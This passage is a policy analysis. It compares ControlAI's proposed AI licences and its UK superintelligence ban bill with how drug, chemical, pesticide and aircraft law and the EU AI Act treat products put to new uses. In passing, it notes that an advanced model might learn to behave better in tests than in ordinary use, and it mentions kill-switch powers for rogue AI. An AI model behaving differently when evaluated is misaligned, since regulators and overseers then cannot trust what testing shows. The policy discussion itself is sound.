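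A significant increase in capability rules out automatic approval, and the regulator would have to review the model again, but someone has to notice the increase first. A company that makes radiology software has little reason to test whether it can hack, and ControlAI doesn't require such a test. The company might also have used another language model to write the training examples, as many developers do. The rule against AI improving AI, read literally, would forbid that regardless of the result.

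### The British and general briefs

Only the American brief includes the declaration of purposes and sectors. ControlAI also wrote a British version, in which the AI Security Institute would become the regulator, and a general version for use in any country. Both have the same three licences and thresholds, but their application licence covers only changes to a model, and any application that doesn't significantly increase the model's capabilities gets automatic approval. Neither mentions sector approvals, although existing laws on medical devices and finance would presumably still apply.

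| Event | American brief | British and general briefs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds the radiology tool | It declares a purpose and a sector, and the regulator reviews the application | Approval is automatic |
| A brokerage firm builds a trading program on the same model | The firm makes its own declaration, and approval is automatic only if the program is "substantially similar" | Approval is automatic |
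| Fine-tuning makes the model better at hacking | The regulator reviews it if the increase is "significant" | The regulator reviews it if the increase is "significant" |

Under the British version, the regulator would never ask about a model's purpose, so a company would gain nothing by describing it too narrowly. The regulator also wouldn't learn what anyone was using the model for. ControlAI seems to have written the declaration to win over members of Congress who favour sector rules, and not to have considered it essential elsewhere.

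The general brief proposes stricter penalties. If a developer violated a prohibition, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The American brief includes the power to shut down a model or application, but it names no penalty for a false declaration, which is surprising in a scheme aimed at "unscrupulous" companies.

### Which part closes the gap?

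The declaration would deal with part of the problem in ControlAI's footnote. Under the American scheme, each company that built an application on the radiology developer's model would need its own licence, and the regulator would have a record of the declared uses. A company that sold advice on drug doses under a radiology licence would break its terms, even if the FDA had not yet decided whether the product was a medical device.

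Honest developers would need a licence too. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is also an application, so OpenAI would need permission to sell it.

But a record of uses doesn't show what a model can do. The radiology developer could fill in its declaration truthfully and never mention software flaws, because it doesn't plan to look for any. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't building an application, so they declare nothing. OpenAI might never have sought an application licence for the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident.

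The training licence and the prohibitions, which apply to the model itself, cover these dangers. A developer would gain little by seeking approval for one narrow use if the regulator had examined the whole model well, because the regulator would already know what else the model could do. Declaring that the model is for radiology would also do little to correct the mistakes of a poor examination.

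Another problem with the American training licence is that ControlAI asks developers for plans to manage the risks of AI "for their intended use". A developer that intended to sell radiology tools could write a thorough plan about misread X-rays and leave out hacking. The British and general briefs avoid this by requiring plans that match the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, where governments and companies addressed severe risks from advanced models. In the American scheme, only the prohibitions make up for the weaker wording, because a safety case has to cover the model's dangerous capabilities whether or not the developer intends to use them.

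The application licence adds a review of changes made after training, which a training licence can't provide. Another company may fine-tune the model months later, when the training licence is already settled. For the most serious risks, this review could matter more than the declaration of purpose, even though the footnote defends the application licence only as a way to prevent evasion.

### What ControlAI leaves undefined

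ControlAI's brief for legislators is a few pages long, too short to include every definition that a statute needs. But some of the missing definitions would determine whether the licence closes the gap.

"Substantially similar" could refer to the model, the purpose, the sector or the users. It is also unclear whether a company may compare its application with anyone's licence or only with its own. A series of small changes might let a company avoid a full review. A tool that drafts radiology reports resembles one that suggests a diagnosis, which resembles one that suggests a treatment, so several automatic approvals could take a company from drafting reports to setting drug doses.

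Legislators would need a way to measure a "significant" increase in capability. They could use scores on particular tests, but then they would have to decide which tests a radiology tool must take. They could also measure the amount of additional training, as the Commerce Department did in a January 2025 export rule on AI models. The rule set a numerical limit on how much further training a company could give certain models before controls applied, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct. A numerical limit gives companies certainty, but the radiology example shows that a small amount of fine-tuning could matter a great deal.

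The purpose of a general assistant is the hardest to define. OpenAI could declare that ChatGPT answers questions and carries out tasks in every sector, which would be accurate but almost uninformative. If the regulator accepted that, it would also have to decide which sector approvals the assistant needed. Requiring all of them would keep ChatGPT off the market for years, while requiring none would leave its medical and financial uses as lightly regulated as they are now. The regulator could instead insist on a list of specific purposes, but then general assistants could hardly exist in their present form. ControlAI might welcome that result because it prefers narrow AI, though its brief doesn't propose it.

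It is also unclear who would need a licence. A start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells the result is clearly building an application. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a commercial chatbot may be building one too. Because the licence would apply only to applications built on a licensed model, a company could avoid it by choosing a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, even if that model performed just as well.

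ControlAI doesn't explain on what grounds the regulator could refuse an application, or whether the regulator must pass the declarations on to the FDA and other sector agencies. If it doesn't pass them on, those agencies, whose rules the licence is supposed to protect, might never learn that a company had declared a use in their field.

### From licences to prohibition

In 2026 ControlAI campaigned for outright prohibition in Britain. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons in September.

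The group had proposed prohibitions before. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, and the licensing briefs include a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drops the application licence and all other licences, and it contains no threshold in FLOP.

It defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system in Britain could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

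The bill would also restrict what it calls precursors. The Home Secretary would have to make rules about four skills that might bring a system closer to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control. Developers would have to filter their training data and make sure fine-tuning did not reward these skills. Automated AI research would be a crime.

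Under the bill, a developer's declared purpose, which is so important to the application licence, would matter very little. Suppose the radiology developer trained its model in Britain and deliberately made it better at breaking into computers without human help. The bill would treat this as helping to develop superintelligence, and the developer could not defend itself by proving that it meant to produce benefits or that the work was incidental to other research. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume that the developer had created a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that it had acted unreasonably.

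The closest thing to a declaration is a requirement that certain suppliers of computing power record who their customers are, how much computing each one gets and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". This resembles the compute licence more than the application licence, because the government would learn about a training run, not about the products that companies later build on the model. Inspectors could also demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the developer watch, which would help uncover abilities the developer had not mentioned.

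The bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The second reading was due on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

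ControlAI has not relied on licences in its other 2026 campaigns either. It backed an amendment, also from Sobel, that would let British ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). In the United States, it advised on the superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

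ControlAI does not appear to have withdrawn the licensing scheme. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulations on the most powerful AI, which could include licences. But ControlAI now focuses on bans and emergency powers, and members of Congress who like the application licence would have to work out most of the details themselves.

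## How do other industries treat a product approved for one use and put to another?

Congress could borrow some of the missing details from older laws. American regulators have dealt for decades with products put to new uses, such as an epilepsy drug prescribed for menopausal hot flashes or a passenger jet used to carry freight. The laws differ on who must seek new permission and how much of the product the regulator re-examines.

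### Drugs

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, which specifies the disease, the patients and how they should take the drug. Approval is this specific because evidence that a product is safe and effective for one use "provides no guarantee" for another, according to FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). A manufacturer may not sell a drug for an unapproved use, even if the drug is approved for another. To add a use to the label, the manufacturer must give the FDA evidence for it.

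Doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use if they judge it medically appropriate, according to the FDA's patient page *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021) explains that the FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while the states regulate doctors.

Off-label prescribing is common, though estimates vary with the method. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) compares about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the patients' recorded conditions. In 25 percent of cases, the patient had none of the conditions for which the FDA had approved the drug. Counting only the condition linked to the prescription raised the off-label share to 44 percent. Earlier estimates that Bodie collected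 range from 12 percent in Canadian primary care to 38 percent in a statistical model of American office visits.

Some fields have much higher off-label rates. Bodie describes a study of 43 cancer drugs in which 56 percent of the 451 uses accepted in a reference work that Medicare relies on were off-label. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (2022) cites a finding that 62 percent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription.

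The evidence behind these prescriptions is uneven. In the cancer study, 91 percent of the off-label uses were well accepted by specialists' standards, but a 2006 study of office-based doctors found strong scientific support for only 27 percent of off-label prescriptions. In *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) estimate that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions in 2019 for trazodone, a drug approved only for depression. Doctors frequently prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety, where its value is uncertain. Bodie points out that once doctors have adopted a new use, the manufacturer may see no reason to pay for trials. A model developer with one narrow approval and many paying customers would have a similar reason not to seek approval for other uses.

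Enforcement therefore concentrates on what manufacturers say. A company that promotes an unapproved use can face prosecution, although the FDA's 2025 guidance, which did not take effect immediately, would let companies send doctors sound journal articles with suitable disclosures. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) puts the fines for illegal off-label promotion since 2004 at more than $15 billion. It also examines whether one of the largest cases changed what doctors prescribed. In January 2009 Eli Lilly agreed to pay more than $1.4 billion for promoting olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for unapproved uses such as dementia. In the states that had joined the federal case, the number of new off-label users had been falling by nearly 2 percent a month before the settlement but stopped falling afterward.

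That result suggests that a fine several years later doesn't undo a habit doctors have formed. It doesn't prove that the ban on promotion is useless, because the promotion at issue had ended by 2005 and the data, which came from a commercial insurer, may reveal little about elderly patients with dementia.

Off-label prescribing also relies on a professional who knows the patient and can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. No such professional is involved when someone asks a general chatbot how much of a medicine to take.

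### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it manufactures a new chemical. After reviewing the chemical, the EPA can order the company to limit how it makes or uses the substance, for example by keeping it out of rivers. The order binds only that company, so the EPA usually also issues a significant new use rule, which lists activities that no manufacturer or processor may begin without giving the agency at least 90 days' notice.

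EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* sets out what makes a new use of a chemical significant. The agency must consider how much companies will produce, whether the use changes how people or the environment are exposed to the chemical, and whether it increases the amount or duration of exposure. The agency can also list circumstances that nobody reasonably expects but that would be worrying if they arose. When it receives a notice, it must assess the use and can limit or prohibit it.

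Under the EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25-1.5e)* (2026), a company that notifies the agency of a significant new use for a chemical can't begin that use until the EPA finishes its review, even if the 90-day review period has passed. The company usually doesn't have to run new tests and can submit the information it has or can reasonably obtain, but submitting no test data makes restrictions more likely. The EPA estimates that a notice costs a large business $45,000 and a small one $14,500, including the fee.

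The rules cover more than 1,000 chemicals, but the EPA received only 55 notices from companies in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. This could mean that the rules work, since most of the listed uses break an earlier restriction, and a company that respects the restriction doesn't have to send a notice. It could also mean that some companies start new uses without notifying the EPA, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

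A court case exposed a weakness in rules that depend on whether a use is "new". Inhance Technologies has treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983. The process creates PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals linked to health problems, and in December 2023 the EPA ordered the company to stop producing them. Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* reports that the agency counted any use it had not known about as new. The Fifth Circuit rejected this and threw out the orders in March 2024. It held that a forty-year-old process could not be a significant new use, according to Fox Rothschild's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Orders Regulating PFAS Under Significant New Use Rule* (2024).

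An AI law with the same wording would also miss existing uses, and people already ask general assistants medical, legal and financial questions. Congress would have to cover those uses expressly. The law would also need a cut-off date, to keep companies from rushing to start a use while officials write the rule. The EPA handles this by treating a use as new if it begins after the agency publishes its proposal.

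Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* found in 2026 that the EPA was also falling further behind its deadlines under the chemicals law as a whole. If companies had to wait for an AI regulator's decision and the regulator fell behind, the delay would cost them far more than the fee.

### Pesticides

The EPA regulates pesticides under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. A manufacturer submits data on the product and on each crop or place where people will use it. The agency then approves a label that specifies details such as the permitted crops, the maximum dose and the protective clothing. To add a crop, the manufacturer must apply to amend the registration. The EPA can reuse what it knows about the product's toxicity and concentrate on the new exposure, including any residue on food.

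Federal pesticide law also binds the user. A farmer who sprays peaches with a pesticide labelled only for cotton breaks federal law, whereas a doctor who prescribes an epilepsy drug for hot flashes does not. However, farmers can generally use a lower dose than the label specifies, or treat a pest it doesn't list, if the crop is on the label and the label doesn't forbid it.

States do most of the enforcement, which proved difficult in the summer of 2016. Monsanto had begun selling soybean seeds engineered to survive the weedkiller dicamba before the EPA had approved any dicamba product for spraying over the growing plants. The seeds made it attractive to spray older dicamba products illegally, and some farmers did so despite the label. The chemical drifted onto their neighbours' fields, and Missouri alone received more than 100 complaints.

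Neighbours could tell from damaged crops that something was wrong, but a person who uses a radiology model to look for flaws in software leaves no such trace for others to report.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design through a type certificate, and separately allows a manufacturer to build copies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest this as one possible template for approving the training and release of AI systems.

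Anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft design needs FAA approval for it. The original manufacturer can apply to amend its certificate, while another company needs a supplemental type certificate. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on whether the aircraft is safe to fly, and major otherwise.

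The FAA requires approval for a change to an aircraft's design, whatever the purpose of the change. Turning a passenger jet into a freighter requires a supplemental certificate because the conversion involves cutting a large cargo door and strengthening the floor. Flying the same unmodified jet on charters requires no new design approval, though the operator may need a different permit. The FAA concentrates on the change and the parts it affects, unless the change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

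It can be hard to tell which parts a change affects. In September 1998 a Swissair MD-11 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Its in-flight entertainment system had been installed under a supplemental type certificate. Canadian investigators found a damaged cable from the system in the area where the fire probably began, though they couldn't establish that it was the only cause. They also found that the switch pilots used to cut power to the cabin during a smoke emergency did not turn the entertainment system off. The people who approved the installation had missed its effect on the emergency procedure.

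### The four systems and the application licence

| System | Who must return? | What is the trigger? | What does the regulator examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The manufacturer, but not the doctor | The manufacturer wants to sell the drug for a new use | The whole drug at first, then mainly evidence on the new use |
| Chemicals | Any manufacturer or processor | A use that the EPA has listed as significant and new | The chemical in that use |
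| Pesticides | The manufacturer, while users must obey the label | A use that the label doesn't allow | The whole product at first, then the added use |
| Aircraft | Whoever changes the design | A major change to the aircraft | The change and the parts it affects |
| Application licence | The company building the application | A new application or a modified model | The declared purposes and sectors, and the safety of a modified model |

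In most of these systems, the second review can be narrow because the regulator has already examined the whole product. The FDA, for example, knows how a drug affects the liver before anyone proposes a second use. Chemicals are a partial exception, because Congress let some 60,000 existing ones stay on the market without review when it passed the law in 1976. ControlAI's scheme follows the usual pattern, with the training licence as the first examination. Without a training licence, the regulator would be licensing applications of a model it had never examined, much like issuing a supplemental certificate for an uncertified aircraft.

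### Why approval works for drugs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the drug approval system would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator decides from the results whether to allow that step. They consider the combination of tests and a veto essential. Firms do more testing because the regulator demands stronger evidence than they would gather for themselves. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

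A frontier developer that releases a new model every few months would have much the same reason to cooperate, but a start-up with a single application would have less.

Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that let the drug system work. The FDA can identify what it is regulating, usually a molecule, and which firm is responsible for it. Scientists know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can use trials with many patients to estimate how likely those harms are. Companies have to register a drug before they test it on people, so the agency knows a trial is taking place. Selling a secret drug on a large scale is also hard, because insurers pay only for products they recognise.

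Even so, the FDA has trouble once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the manufacturers had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

### Where AI is a poor fit

An AI model is hard to define as a product because a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as new, the same problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Regulators also can't pool evidence as they do for drugs. Thousands of patients take the same drug, but ten companies may each run a different version of a model, and an accident with one version may reveal little about the others.

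A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, but a thief could use an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a government should require approval for large training runs, some later modifications to models, and running large data centres. These are close to the three activities ControlAI wants to license.

Deep uncertainty is a more serious problem. For some risks, experts can describe what might go wrong but can't estimate how likely it is, and there may be other risks that nobody has imagined. Developers look for dangers by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators use. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach an advanced model to behave better in a test than in ordinary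 use, which is a difficulty that banks don't have.

A bad drug usually harms only the people who take it, but an AI model trained in a country with weak rules could endanger people everywhere. Agreement between countries therefore matters more for AI than for medicines. Countries don't always compete to have the weakest rules, however. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation and later became stricter.

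The last difficulty is that many organisations are involved. The company that deploys a model can greatly affect its risk, but is often less able to test it than the developer is. Drug regulators can rely on doctors, courts and large compliance departments to help control what happens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell find that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. By contrast, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

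Carpenter and Ezell judge the biggest obstacles to approval regulation for AI to be enforcement and the lack of established signs that a catastrophe is likely, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. Some of the conditions that drug approval relies on exist only because the law created them. The FDA can see drug trials, for example, because companies must register. The drug system also took decades to build. In 1906 Congress let officials act only against drugs already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the objection that AI regulation can't safely develop this slowly, because the worst accident might come early.

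Their analysis is mainly about models, and it applies unevenly to ControlAI's licences. Deep uncertainty is the main problem for the training licence, because the regulator has to look for dangers that may have no precedent. The application licence is most affected by the shifting product and the many companies involved, since it places duties on the firms that know least about the model. The application licence could still work for an ordinary medical or financial tool, where experts know what failure looks like.

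### The closest parallel

Significant new use rules resemble the application licence most closely. A chemical, like a general-purpose model, is often an ingredient that one company makes and many others put into products. Both systems require companies to report a new use before starting it, including companies that had no part in the first review. Supplemental type certificates are a better match for fine-tuning, because they cover changes to the product itself.

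ControlAI could also learn from the EPA's rules, which list the uses that need a notice so that a company can check before it invests. Under the application licence, a company would have to work out whether its product was "substantially similar" to one with a licence. An AI regulator could instead examine a model under the training licence and publish a list of the uses that need review. The regulator might let companies build writing tools freely, for example, but require a review before anyone connected the model to laboratory equipment.

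The parallel with chemicals fails because software can be put to a new use faster and at less cost. A company that wants to use a chemical in a new way has to buy it, adapt a factory and ship the result, so a 90-day wait may add little to its schedule. Software needs none of these steps. The brokerage firm in the earlier example could start using the radiology developer's model to trade shares the same afternoon it decided to, and a hospital clerk could ask the model to look for flaws in the hospital's network by typing one sentence.

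Chemical law also places the duty to give notice on manufacturers and processors rather than on most users. That is reasonable when a new use needs equipment and a supply chain. But users of a general AI assistant often invent new uses themselves, and the company that built the application may not know about them. A government could require a company to give notice before selling a trading program, but it could hardly require 90 days' notice before every new request to a chatbot. Pesticide law does bind users, but an AI regulator that copied it would have to find out what millions of people were typing.

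## How does the EU AI Act treat a general-purpose model put to a high-risk use?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for applications with high-risk purposes and another for general-purpose models, whatever they are used for. A company that builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model has to follow both. The Act therefore tries to combine sectoral and model-level regulation, although the high-risk rules won't start to apply until December 2027.

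### Two sets of rules

An application can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that older EU law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may appear in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. The provider of a high-risk application must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the application is accurate and secure.

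The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, during the negotiations. In December 2022 the member states proposed extending the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties for model developers.

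The lower tier covers all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers' main duties are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

The upper tier covers models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached the threshold or will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the upper tier, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

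Whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply depends on what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't count. A general-purpose model also remains general-purpose if its developer sells it as a radiology model.

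### The radiology developer in Europe

The developer in the earlier example trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sought approval only for a tool that drafts radiology reports. In the EU, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a product sold there, so this developer would have to meet the upper-tier duties even if it never sold the model in any other form. The EU rules address the scenario in ControlAI's footnote more directly than FDA approval does, because the developer must look for other dangers even if its product is narrow.

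The high-risk rules would cover only some of the model's four abilities. A product that drafts reports from X-rays or recommends drug doses would probably be a medical device that an outside body must assess. Trading shares isn't on the Annex III list, whose financial entries concern credit scores and life and health insurance. Finding flaws in software isn't on the list either, but the EU's code of practice for model developers includes cyberattacks among the systemic risks developers should always assess.

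A developer outside the EU might try to avoid the model rules by selling only to customers outside the EU. If one of those customers then brings a product built on the model to the EU, the Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer clearly ruled out use in the EU. If the developer did rule it out, the customer becomes the model's provider, though it may know much less about how the developer made the model.

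### When a customer changes the purpose

Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general writing assistant and starts to sell it as a tool for ranking job applicants. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text of the provision, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
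- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The agency has done the third, so it takes on all the provider's duties. An employer that bought the same assistant for writing letters and used it to rank applicants would be in the same position. In this respect Article 25 is closer to American pesticide law than to drug law, which doesn't require a doctor to seek approval for a new use.

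The company that first sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Under amendments from July 2026, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The company doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

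The agency could then be responsible for a system it doesn't understand, with no right under this provision to the seller's help. Other parts of the Act reduce the problem: model developers must still give documentation to companies that build on their models, and Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model. The article leaves unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses must still sign one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

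CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, criticises the Act's fixed roles more generally. It accepts that giving one company the main responsibility before release avoids duplicated work. After release, when unforeseen harms are likely and several companies may have contributed to them, it calls rigid roles "counterproductive" and would hold every company in the chain accountable. This criticism is strongest where the original seller has excused itself from helping. But having a single responsible company makes it clear whom a regulator should fine, and shared accountability could let each company blame the others.

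The Act also has no separate role for a company that fine-tunes a model. Depending on what it changed, the company may be a provider of a model, a provider of a system, both or neither. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a classification with separate roles for model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the Annex III list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four things:

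- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The recruitment agency could not rely on the last item by describing its ranking as preparation for a recruiter's decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work. This rules out any tool that scores applicants on their careers, though one that copies their phone numbers into a spreadsheet could qualify.

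A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but it must write down its reasons before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The July 2026 amendments simplified the database entry but kept all three duties. Under Article 80, authorities can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The exemption doesn't apply to medical devices or other regulated products, so the radiology developer couldn't use it.

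### Can a developer exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

A developer of a general assistant might forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service. The Act seems to allow this, since it defines a system's intended purpose mainly by what the provider says it is.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion of high-risk uses would count only if the provider applied it consistently. A company that presents its system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses, so the system is high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote it. For instance, a developer couldn't rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms if it advertised the assistant with a film of a recruiter ranking applicants.

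A developer that also kept recruitment out of its advertisements, examples and documentation would probably avoid both the provider's duties and the duty to help a customer that changed the assistant's purpose, even if the assistant ranked applicants well and some customers used it for that. The rules for general-purpose models would still apply. This is the Act's clearest opportunity for regulatory arbitrage. The developer would not have to make a false statement, and excluding recruitment can be reasonable if it doubts that its assistant is fit to judge people.

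The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version since its consultation closed in July. A court might also find that they go further than the Act allows. They put particular weight on whether a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose.

For one kind of harm, EU lawmakers have stopped relying on the provider's description of a system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and whose provider lacks adequate safeguards. Restrictions on use can be one safeguard,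 but the provider needs measures that demonstrably work.

This test is better for preventing evasion, since officials can try the system and see what it produces. It would be harder to write for recruitment, because ranking applicants is fairly similar to summarising documents, and a provider could hardly block one without damaging the other.

The omnibus also gave the provider's description more weight in deciding what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

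### How much fine-tuning makes a new provider?

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For the radiology developer's model, the threshold is a third of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁵ FLOP. The data centre that trained the model would need 29 days to do that much fine-tuning. The fine-tuning that made the model much better at finding flaws in software took 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, which the same data centre could do in about 42 minutes.

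If a company doesn't know how much computation it took to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model that poses systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, a company that knew the true figure could do three times as much fine-tuning before it became a provider.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. The relative threshold is a sensible way to treat companies equally, but it doesn't measure danger.

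*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a company has to add together the compute used in successive modifications. Three rounds of fine-tuning at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, though no single round would exceed it.

The test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a small modification had created a new and more dangerous model. It seems unlikely to do so often, because it expects companies to become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional cases, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

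The duties also depend on who fine-tunes the model. The original developer must continue to assess systemic risk when it does the fine-tuning itself, but a hospital software company that fine-tunes the model will almost certainly stay below the threshold and have none of the model duties. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The original developer may also remain responsible when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because it still controls the weights.

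### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the model rules:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Ban on sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
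| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Articles 6(3) and 25 are in the postponed part of the Act, so the recruitment agency doesn't yet become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose. For now, Europe has the reverse of a purely sectoral system, because the model rules, which negotiators added late, are in effect and the purpose-based rules from the original proposal are not yet.

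The delay also gives companies time to start selling products before the rules take effect. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system by the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The EPA's cut-off date for new uses of chemicals is meant to prevent this kind of rush. The EU's exemption may not last long for AI products, which change often, but the law leaves room for argument about which changes are significant.

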